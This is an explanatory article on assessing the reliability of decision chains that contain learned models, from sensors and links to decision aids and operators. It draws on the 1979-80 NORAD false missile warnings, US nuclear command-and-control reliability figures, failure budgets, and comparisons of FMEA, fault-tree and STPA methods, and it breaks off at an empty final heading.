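# Assessing the Reliability of AI-Enabled Decision Chains, from Sensors and Communication Links to Decision Aids

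## What a decision chain is and what its reliability means

A decision chain is the sequence of sensors, communication links, computers, decision aids and people through which a signal from the world becomes an action. A smoke detector, the wire to a control panel and the guard who reads the panel form a short chain. Missile warning and air traffic control depend on much longer ones. Many chains now include a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as a detector trained on recorded examples to pick aircraft out of radar returns. A decision aid is software that presents an assessment or recommendation to a person who decides, whether or not it contains a learned model.

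Engineers have long estimated a machine's reliability from how often its parts fail, such as how often a pump seizes or a relay sticks. A decision chain is harder to judge because a wrong message can pass through equipment that is working perfectly. The United States had four well-documented cases of this within seven months, when its missile-attack warning system displayed Soviet launches that had not happened.

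### The false warnings at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated the 1980 incidents, divides the warning system into sensors, computers with their links, and command posts. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Each method could check the other because they relied on different physics. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for North American air defence, had its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radar for submarine-launched missiles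 also sent data directly to all four posts. Data from the other radars reached the other three posts only through NORAD.

The first false warning came on 9 November 1979. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described it in an account for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm*. A test attack scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell this from a real attack and began the procedures for a mass raid. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally and had registered no launches. Brown wrote that the staff resolved the matter in under six minutes, though *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history note, gives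 the figure as eight. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

According to the National Security Archive, the failure came from software that simulated an attack, not from a staff member loading the wrong tape, as newspapers reported. The software was being used to test NORAD's new computers, and its output reached the regular display, though nobody established how. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused the money. After the failure it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to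 *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress.

The 1980 incidents looked different because the command posts' displays disagreed with one another. The counts below come from Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), except for two of the blank displays, which come from a NORAD talking paper in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

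| Date | NORAD | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Nothing | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | Nothing | 9,000 missiles, about as briefly |
| 3 June | Nothing | 2 missiles, then 200; later 2,020 | 200 missiles, twelve minutes after SAC's first; then 220, all shown as having already landed | Nothing |
| 6 June | Nothing | 2,000 missiles | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

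All of this came from a communications multiplexer, a small computer that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously so that each post could tell its line was working. When there was no attack, the fields for the number of missiles held zeros. A faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200, and the other posts' displays showed the result as a count of missiles. NORAD's own display got its data by another route and showed no missiles, and NORAD then had no way of checking what it was sending to the other posts.

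Some doubt remains about whether the chip was at fault. Contractors' engineers blamed it, but according to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. The figure of 9,000 missiles on 28 May is also hard to get from zeros and 2s, and neither Brown's memorandum nor the senators' report explains it. The location of the fault is better established than its exact mechanism.

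Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that officers rejected the 3 June warning for three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers on the displays did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving very different figures. Even so, SAC had ordered its crews to their aircraft to start engines within two minutes, and the alert lasted over half an hour. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. It recurred, a software trap installed after 3 June failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

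Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. By that measure they were right. But a warning chain should also avoid false alarms, and this one raised four while its sensors worked correctly throughout. Testing only the satellites and radars would have revealed no fault. The sensors also helped people recognise the false data, because their readings reached the command posts by a path that bypassed the faulty device.

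### A general chain and an invented one

Most decision chains have the same outline. A sensor turns something in the world into a signal, and a link carries the signal to a computer. Software there, perhaps a learned model, interprets the signal, and a decision aid presents the result to a person, who decides whether to act. In some chains, a machine acts without a person.

The running example is a small, invented warning chain with illustrative figures. Two sensors independently watch for one kind of hazard, such as a fire or an approaching aircraft. Each sensor has its own link and its own learned detector, which classifies the incoming data as hazard or no hazard. A sensor, its link, and its detector make up one channel. Both channels depend on the same computer, which raises an alert on the operator's screen if either detector reports the hazard. The operator then has to respond.

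| Part | Number in the chain | Chance of failing when a real hazard occurs (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 2 | 0.005 each |
| Link | 2, one per sensor | 0.005 each |
| Learned detector | 2, one per sensor | 0.02 each |
| Shared computer | 1 | 0.001 |
| Operator | 1 | 0.01, once there is an alert |

The operator's figure covers only cases in which an alert appears. A missing alert counts as an equipment failure. The table also leaves out false alarms, since every number in it applies only when the hazard is real.

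### Reliability, availability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a part or a chain does its required job, under stated conditions, over a stated time or on a stated occasion. A camera may be very reliable by day and useless in fog, so a reliability figure has no clear meaning without its operating domain, the conditions under which the system is supposed to work.

Availability is the fraction of time that something is ready to do its job. A radar that breaks down once a month and takes an hour to repair will almost never get through a year without a failure, yet it is available about 99.9 per cent of the time. The danger for a warning chain is a breakdown that nobody notices, because the chain then stays out of action until someone tests it or a hazard arrives. NORAD sent a constant stream of zeros so that a dead line would show up at once, but the stream also made it possible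 for the faulty chip to put false missiles on the displays.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe. Suppose the designers of a gas alarm specify that it must sound at a certain concentration, and it does so every time for twenty years. By the definition above, its reliability is excellent. But if the gas injures people at half that concentration, people will be hurt before the alarm sounds. The mistake is in the specification, so testing the alarm against that specification would not reveal it.

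### Failure on demand, and how parts come to fail

A warning chain spends nearly all its time waiting, so the most important question is whether it works when needed. Engineers express this as the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a part or chain fails when it is needed. In the invented chain, the demand is a real hazard. A detector with a probability of failure on demand of 0.02 would miss about one hazard in fifty over the long run, and its reliability for any one hazard is 0.98.

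False alarms need a separate measure, usually a rate such as false alarms per year, because they happen when there is no demand on the chain. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but this was a guess because nobody had kept records before June 1980. Doubts about sensor detections were far more frequent. In 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine conferences. A chain may almost never miss a hazard because it sounds alarms constantly, which is one reason to report both missed hazards and false alarms.

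Parts fail in different ways, which call for different remedies. A random failure comes from wear, damage or chance and happens at an unpredictable time. The NORAD chip is an example, if the official explanation is right. Replacing the failed part fixes the problem, and a spare protects against such failures.

A systematic failure is built into the design or the training and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. NORAD's line-check message had the same format as a real attack warning, so any stray digit in the wrong field would look like missiles, whichever chip had put it there. GAO traced the June warnings to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, while the Pentagon emphasised the hardware. The two explanations are compatible, because a weakness in the design turned a random component failure into a nuclear alert. Replacing the chip would have left that weakness in place.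 NORAD changed the message format and added a display of its outgoing messages. SAC's duty officers were told that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

Performance insufficiency is a wrong result from a part that is working as built. In October 1979 a coastal radar picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, which led to a false report of a launch and an impact. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, with a similar outcome. Both radars were working and detected real objects, but they could not reliably distinguish those objects from missiles.

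Learned models fail mainly in this last way. A trained detector does not wear out, and with fixed settings it normally gives the same answer to the same input. It misses a hazard because that hazard, at that angle and in that light, resembles examples it learned to classify as harmless. There may be no faulty line of code to correct. A spare copy does not help either, since an identical model will miss the same hazard when it receives the same data. Training can also introduce systematic failures, for instance when the people labeling the data consistently mislabel one type of vehicle, and the boundary between the two kinds of failure is not always sharp.

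This affects what a probability of failure on demand, such as 0.02, means. For a sensor, it is largely the chance that the device is broken when it is needed. For a learned detector, it reflects the mix of hazards that occur and the share of them that the detector gets wrong. The same detector would have a different probability of failure on demand in another place or season.

### Series and parallel

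Parts are in series when all of them must work for the job to get done. The reliability of the whole is then the product of the parts' reliabilities, provided that they fail independently of one another. Take five parts in series, each with a reliability of 0.99:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95

Each part fails about once in a hundred demands, and the chain of all five fails about once in twenty. A long chain can therefore be mediocre even when each part is good. A perfect sensor would improve this chain only a little, because the other four parts could still fail.

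Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough. They fail as a group only if all of them fail, which is rare if their failures are independent. It is much less rare if one event, such as a power cut, can disable them together (a common-cause failure). In the invented chain, the sensor, link and detector within each channel are in series. The two channels are in parallel with each other, and the shared computer and the operator are in series with the pair. The other channel therefore keeps running if one sensor breaks, but everything stops if the computer breaks. Engineers can show this kind of structure in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes.

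A chain's arrangement depends on the type of failure in question. The two channels back each other up against missed alarms, because a hazard goes undetected only if both miss it. Either detector can raise the alert alone, however, so the second channel adds another source of false alarms. Designers can require both channels to agree before the alert sounds, a simple form of voting, but then one failed sensor is enough to prevent an alert.

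## Setting the boundary, the failures that count and the target

Before calculating a chain's reliability, an assessor has to decide which parts belong to the chain, which outcomes count as failures and how much failure is tolerable. Each decision can change the result. In the invented chain, whose figures are illustrative and whose parts fail independently, the equipment fails to raise an alert for about 2 real hazards in 1,000, and the operator fails to act on about 10 alerts in 1,000. The probability of failure on demand is 0.002 if the assessor draws the boundary at the operator's screen and 0.012 if the assessor includes the operator. With a target of 0.01, the chain meets the target only if the boundary excludes the operator.

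### Where the nuclear chain begins and ends

Boundaries are hardest to draw around systems that have grown over decades. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, equipment and procedures that warn the US president of an attack and carry the president's orders to the nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, put the number of components at more than 250, including satellites, radars, command posts, land lines and the receivers aboard bombers. Even a complete list would not settle the boundary because, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, most of these systems also serve conventional forces.

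The warning satellites, for example, send their data through one ground station to two warning systems: a strategic one for attacks on North America, and a theatre one for forces abroad that face shorter-range missiles. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which took over the nuclear mission from SAC, treats the theatre system as separate in its 2011 instruction on missile warning, though the two share components. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, warns that a fault in a shared part could spread from one system to the other. He also notes that recent wars have involved hundreds of missile launches in a day, compared with 6 to 20 in a quiet shift at the base that runs the satellites. An assessor of strategic warning could reasonably leave out the theatre displays, but would need to include the load that theatre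 launches put on the shared ground station.

### What the weapon-reliability figures include

Another U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) instruction, issued in June 2020, governs how the armed services produce the reliability figures that nuclear planners use. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained part of this instruction, *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (2025), through a freedom-of-information request, but most of the text remains classified. Hayes (2026) describes the released part in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

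Weapon system reliability, the main figure, is the probability that a warhead detonates at its designated point under given conditions, ignoring enemy action. For land-based missiles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023), it is the product of the reliabilities of launch, powered flight, guidance, re-entry vehicle and warhead. It applies only to available missiles, so a missile out of service for repair does not lower it. Planners calculate the probability of arrival by multiplying weapon system reliability by the chances that the weapon survives until launch, gets through the enemy's defences and does not strike terrain on the way.

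That product omits the chance that the launch order reaches the crew. The services estimate the probability that crews receive a valid order and complete every necessary step within a time limit, and they report the results to find weaknesses and trends. The instruction excludes this estimate from weapon system reliability. The real values are secret, but Hayes shows the effect with made-up numbers. If a missile's reliability is 0.90 and the crew's chance of receiving and acting on the order is 0.85, the probability of success is 0.765.

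Hayes argues that the omission may give commanders false confidence. Whether it does depends on what they want to know. The figure without the crew is right for a planner who wants to know what a missile will do after launch, but it is too high for judging whether a president's order will have its intended effect, because that depends on the whole chain.

Multiplying by 0.85 does not fully fix it, either. Suppose planners assign two missiles to one target. If all failures are independent, Hayes's numbers give a 94 per cent chance that at least one missile works. If both missiles depend on the same crew and the same message, the chance is 84 per cent, because one lost order stops both.

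STRATCOM also grades the radio links between its airborne launch-control aircraft and the missile silos. It rates connectivity of 99 per cent over a year as green and anything below 96 per cent as red. Hayes found no explanation of how a drop in a link's grade should change the crew figure. He also repeats a 1987 objection by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary. Carter argued that the chance of a message getting through in a nuclear war changes from minute to minute as relays and power supplies fail, and depends on so many assumptions that a single number means little. Peacetime tests therefore support claims only about peacetime, and the boundary includes the stated conditions as well as the list of equipment.

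### AI inside the boundary and outside it

The AI publicly known to be in US nuclear systems is mostly in warning and data processing. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems in which rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators validate the result. It also describes Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for NORAD. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the record of a workshop of 30 specialists, likewise places existing AI mainly in early warning and signals processing.

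Little had changed by 2026. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. In November, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still described the technology that detects and tracks possible launches as semi-automated.

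Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, appears to disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as AI, since many people would not apply the word to rule-based launch detection. For a reliability assessment, the label matters less than whether a component is a learned model, because the designers of a learned model cannot work out from explicit rules how it will treat an unfamiliar input.

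Shanahan's larger argument is that the boundary of a review should include the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and information networks that feed nuclear systems. Suppose a learned model misidentifies vehicles in drone footage, an analyst includes the result in an intelligence summary, and a commander relies on the summary when advising the president. AI would then have shaped a nuclear decision without being part of NC3, and the president might not know it. Shanahan also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. STRATCOM's promise to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decision does not meet this concern, because the human may be relying on distorted information.

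Almost everything a military does could feed into a nuclear decision, and nobody can review all of it. Shanahan accepts that no current simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a crisis. A workable rule is to trace backwards from the decision and include any source whose error could change that decision without another source exposing the error. For everything else, the assessors can write down what they have assumed and who is responsible for checking it.

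The US has no agreed method for such a review. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no guidance or metrics for judging proposed uses of AI in NC3, or for comparing them with other ways of giving leaders more time. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a standard method. STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains US warheads would write it, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents false content when given data similar to what it would process in service. They would also observe how operators use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on both the model and its users.

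These are sensible tests, and testing tired operators is better than testing the software alone. But the memo proposes no tolerable failure probability, so an evaluator could complete every test and still not know whether the result was good enough. Its framework covers only AI within NC3 and warhead maintenance, so it would leave out the drone footage in Shanahan's argument.

### Missed, false and late

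Cortino and Murphy describe an "always/never" requirement for nuclear forces. A president's launch order must always lead to a launch, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. Extra checks that block a false order can also block or delay a real one. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 3150.02* (2014) sets the safety and security standards for the "never" half, which cover accidents, unauthorised launches, inadvertent launches and the physical security of weapons. One reliability figure cannot express both halves, because a missile that could not fire at all would have zero reliability but would never launch by accident.

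Warning systems face a similar conflict, and STRATCOM's 2011 instruction resolves it differently for theatre and strategic warning. Theatre forces may have very little time before a short-range missile lands, so their system puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Strategic warning has "little room for error" because a false report could contribute to a nuclear war. Performance that is acceptable for theatre warning could therefore be intolerable for strategic warning.

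The balance can also shift during use. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to send a missile report, which guards against accidental reports. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one. Reports then go out faster, but a false-report rate measured in peacetime may no longer hold.

What counts as a failure depends on such rules. Under the 2011 instruction, a type of sensor rates green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat could come. In missile tests, Air Force Global Strike Command counts a warhead as a reliability failure, and leaves it out of the accuracy records, if it misses its target by more than three and a half times the radius within which half the warheads fall. Raising this threshold would improve the reliability figure and worsen the accuracy figure, with no change to the missiles.

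A correct result that arrives too late is also a failure. STRATCOM's crew figure, for example, counts only orders that crews carry out within the time limit. Suppose the operator in the invented chain eventually responds to 99 alerts in 100, but to only 95 within the thirty seconds that the hazard allows. The operator's probability of failure is then 0.05, and the whole chain's rises from 0.012 to about 0.052.

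### Rates and probabilities

The target for missed alarms is a probability per demand, and the target for false alarms is a rate. Even a small probability of a false alarm per judgement can produce a high rate. A detector that judges a scene once a second makes about 31.5 million judgements a year. If it wrongly reports a hazard once in a million judgements, it produces about 32 false alarms a year. If a real hazard occurs once in ten years, operators will see more than 300 false alarms for each real one, which affects how they respond.

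Equipment data often come as failures per hour, and turning them into a probability per demand takes one more piece of information: how long a fault stays hidden. Imagine a link that breaks, on average, once in 100,000 hours, with no sign that it has done so. Technicians test it every month, or about every 730 hours. A break can happen at any point between tests, so on average it lasts half that time before they find it:

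(1 ÷ 100,000) × (730 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.0037

That is the chance that the link is down when a hazard arrives. With one test a year, the chance rises twelvefold to about 0.044, even though the link breaks just as often. For this reason IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the probability of failure on demand for functions needed no more than once a year and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for those needed more often.

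### From severity to a tolerable probability

Civil aviation has the best-known method for setting targets. Engineers list the ways in which a system's failure could affect a flight, put each into a severity class, and look up the highest tolerable probability for that class. American and European regulators use much the same ladder for large aeroplanes:

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour |
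|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew or noticeably smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in 1 billion |

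Regulators derived the last figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, which gave one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. That figure is less exact than it looks, because the number 100 was chosen for convenience rather than counted. Regulators also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

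A failure's severity class depends on its effect, not on which equipment fails. If an altitude display goes blank, the pilots can turn to another instrument, but if it shows a believable wrong altitude, they may fly into the ground, so engineers usually set a stricter target for the wrong reading. Missed and false alarms need separate classes for the same reason. With a smoke alarm, a missed fire is usually worse than a false alarm, but the false warnings at NORAD showed that a false nuclear alert can't be treated as a minor fault.

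For a chain that waits for rare hazards, the tolerable failure rate must also be converted into a probability of failure per demand. Suppose the people responsible for the invented chain can tolerate one hazard without a response in 1,000 years, and hazards occur about once in ten years. The chain will face about 100 hazards in that time and may fail on one of them, so the target is 0.01 per demand. If hazards occurred every year, the target would be 0.001.

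### Dividing the target into budgets

A target for the whole chain does not tell the engineer who chooses the computer how good it has to be. The designers therefore divide it into failure budgets. For parts in series, the chain's probability of failure is never more than the sum of the parts' probabilities, even if their failures are related, so the target is safe if the parts meet their budgets and the budgets add up to no more than the target. One possible division of the 0.01 is:

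| Part | Failure budget | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels missing the hazard | 0.002 | 0.0009, if they fail independently |
| Shared computer | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Operator | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Reserve for causes that nobody has identified | 0.001 | Unknown |

The operator's probability of failing to respond is higher than the target allows. Better sensors or learned detectors can't make up for this, because the chain's failure probability would be about 0.011 even with perfect channels. The designers would have to make a response more likely, perhaps by sending the alert to a second person, or persuade whoever set the target to relax it.

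The budget for the two channels depends heavily on the channels failing independently. Each channel misses about 3 hazards in 100. If both always missed the same hazards, the pair's failure probability would also be about 0.03, fifteen times its budget.

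## Finding the ways a chain can fail

A failure budget covers only the failures that engineers have identified, and the reserve for all the others is a guess. Engineers have three main methods for finding more. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each part and works up to the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works down to its causes. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands and information that pass between parts. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses all three, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

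### Working upward from each part

In an FMEA, analysts list the ways in which each part can fail, called failure modes. For each one they write down a possible cause, the effect on the whole system and how anyone would notice. A worksheet for the invented warning chain might contain these rows:

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the chain | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
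| Sensor | Keeps sending an old image | Its software freezes | Its channel misses the hazard, but the other can still raise the alert | The time stamps stop advancing |
| Link | Delivers no data | Someone cuts the cable | As above | The computer receives no messages |
| Learned detector | Classifies a real hazard as harmless | The hazard looks unlike the training examples | As above, unless the other detector makes the same mistake | No sign |
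| Shared computer | Stops | Its power supply fails | No alert, whatever the detectors report | The screen goes blank |
| Operator | Does not respond to an alert | Another task takes up the operator's attention | Nobody acts | No sign, unless a second person is watching |

A dead link or computer is easy to notice, but a detector that misses a hazard produces the same output as one that correctly finds nothing. The detector's row therefore needs more work than the others. It is also too vague to act on, because it does not list which hazards the detector misses or when.

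Analysts usually score each row for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. On a scale of 1 to 5, a stopped computer might score 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 and a missed detection 3 × 3 × 5 = 45, so the team would start with the detector. The number is only a rough guide, because a deadly failure that almost never happens (5 × 1 × 3) gets the same 15 as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5 × 3).

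The main weakness of FMEA is that it considers failures one at a time, so the worksheet has no row for a frozen sensor in one channel combined with a cut cable in the other. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) add in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that FMEA often misses interactions between components and problems at the interfaces between subsystems. They also note that analysts have to speculate when a technology has no history of failures, as is often the case with a newly trained detector.

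### Working downward from the missing alert

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile. Analysts begin with one unwanted event and ask what could directly cause it. They join the causes with an OR gate if any one is enough, or an AND gate if all must happen, then repeat the question for each cause. For the invented chain, the unwanted event is that a real hazard occurs and no alert reaches the operator.

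1. No alert appears if the shared computer fails or if both channels miss the hazard. Either is enough, so an OR gate joins them.
2. Both channels miss the hazard only if channel 1 misses it and channel 2 misses it. An AND gate joins them.
3. Channel 1 misses the hazard if its sensor, its link or its detector fails. An OR gate joins the three, and channel 2 has an identical one.

With C for the computer, S for a sensor, L for a link and D for a detector, the whole tree fits on one line:

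No alert = C or [(S1 or L1 or D1) and (S2 or L2 or D2)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives ten minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that together cause the event:

- C alone
- S1 with S2, L2 or D2
- L1 with S2, L2 or D2
- D1 with S2, L2 or D2

Losing S1, S2 and L1 together also prevents an alert, but that set is not minimal, because S1 and S2 are enough.

The list is useful even before any probabilities are calculated. It contains one single-part set, the computer, so this design would break the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. If the computer required both detectors to agree, the AND gate would become an OR gate, and the list would be seven single-part sets. In the original design, extending the event to "nobody responds to the hazard" would add the operator as a second single-part set.

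A fault tree shows only the causes of the event at its top. In 1979, test software at NORAD displayed a false attack. A tree for missed attacks would not have led anyone to that software, so false alarms need their own tree. A tree also contains only the causes that the analysts thought of, and a basic tree leaves out the order in which events happen. It shows D1 and D2 as separate events even if one cause could produce both, so the analysts then have to search for shared causes.

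### Failures in which no part breaks

Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this signal, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

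Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA to find failures of this kind. Analysts follow four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and where the system's boundary lies.
2. Draw the controllers, human or automatic, with the commands they give and the information they receive.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

A command can be unsafe in several ways. A controller may fail to give it when it is needed, or give it when it does harm. The timing or order may be wrong, or the command may stop too soon or go on too long.

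In the invented chain, the computer gives the alert and the operator orders the response. Suppose the hazard is an approaching aircraft and the operator sees only the screen. Two unsafe control actions show how the method works.

**The computer gives no new alert when a second aircraft approaches.** The designers made the computer group all detections within ten minutes under one alert so that the operator would not get too many alerts. The operator identifies the first aircraft as an expected visitor and closes the alert. Five minutes later a dangerous aircraft appears, both detectors report it, and the computer adds the report to the closed alert.

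**The operator calls off the response while the aircraft is still approaching.** The aircraft has flown behind a ridge, so both detectors correctly report no detection. The computer clears the alert, and the operator concludes that the danger has passed.

No part has failed in either case, so neither would appear in the FMEA worksheet or the fault tree above. Each leads to a new requirement. The computer must open a new alert for a new aircraft, and the screen must show whether an aircraft has left or gone out of sight.

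The main thing STPA lacks is a way to rank what it turns up. It gives no probabilities, so the results do not fit directly into a failure budget, and there can be a lot of them. The analysis of a fully automated vehicle in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) produced 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. (In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the system, such as an aircraft approaching with no response under way, rather than the aircraft itself.)

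### How the methods compare

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA revealed all the causes that the older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. Other researchers' results have been more mixed.

Software researchers applied FMEA and STPA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does not react. One analyst found 22 hazards using STPA, and another found 21 using FMEA in roughly the same time. Of the 30 distinct hazards, only 11 were on both lists. Another 11 came only from STPA, and eight came only from FMEA. Of the hazards found only by STPA, eight involved software and two involved interactions between components. Those found only by FMEA included a slow operating system and an attacker posing as a measuring device, and none involved interactions between components. Neither analyst found a hazard caused by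 human error. Because a different person used each method, some of the difference may be due to the analysts rather than the methods.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared all three methods. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The students derived safety requirements for the software, and the researchers compared each result with all the requirements found by any method.

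| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best but took longest, which does not fit the handbook's claim about cost. The evidence is thin, though, because the table rests on nine group results from students with little experience of safety analysis. The researchers also based their list of types partly on a scheme that Leveson devised, which may have favoured her method. Since no method produced half of the known requirements, a team that relies on one of them will probably miss many requirements.

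Reports from working engineers favour STPA, but they rarely include a fair comparison. According to a slide presentation by Kim, two people spent three months applying it to the US missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analyses. They found so many flaws that the military delayed deployment by six months to fix them. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes training in which 59 staff of the US nuclear regulator found real flaws in control systems that teams using older methods had overlooked. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. Both accounts describe a second analysis, and a second team often finds something new whatever method it uses. Neither account gives the number of flaws that STPA missed.

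The regulator's staff also warned that the quality of an STPA depends on the competence of the people doing it, which the agency had no criteria for judging. The same is true of FMEA, which relies heavily on brainstorming. Using two methods, with different people for each, is a reasonable precaution. Engineers have also combined STPA with fault trees for digital controls in nuclear plants, so that unsafe control actions can become events in a tree.

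### What learned models add

"Classifies a real hazard as harmless" is one row in the worksheet, but it covers several problems that call for different remedies. At least four entries should replace it:

| Entry | Example in the invented chain | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the operating domain | Snow covers a site where the designers planned only for a mild climate | Compare incoming data with the training data |
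| Drift, a change in the data or in what they mean after training | A new type of aircraft becomes common | Test regularly on recent, correctly labelled cases |
| Overconfidence | The detector is 99 per cent certain that a real hazard is harmless | Compare stated confidence with actual results |
| Triggering condition | The aircraft approaches from the direction of a low sun | Test separately under each condition |

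A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a performance insufficiency. The term comes from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that covers danger arising without any fault. Low sun, for example, is an ordinary condition within the operating domain, so a check for unfamiliar inputs may not flag it. Testing on a fixed set of old recordings can also miss drift, because it may detect a change in the software but cannot detect a change in the aircraft.

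An ordinary fault tree contains mainly faults, such as broken parts or software that departs from its specification. Engineers can extend it to include performance insufficiencies. Under "detector 1 misses the hazard", they put an OR gate with two branches. One branch is a fault, such as a corrupted copy of the model. The other is an AND gate that combines low sun with the detector's weakness in low sun, because neither causes a miss without the other.

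The extension can change the conclusion. If both detectors have this weakness, one minimal cut set consists of low sun, detector 1's weakness and detector 2's weakness. The weaknesses are permanent features of the trained models, so low sun is enough to bring about the whole set, which makes it more likely than a three-member set would usually be. If one hazard in 100 arrives out of a low sun, both detectors will miss at least one hazard in 100. Multiplying their miss rates as if the misses were independent gives 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500.

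### An AI version of FMEA

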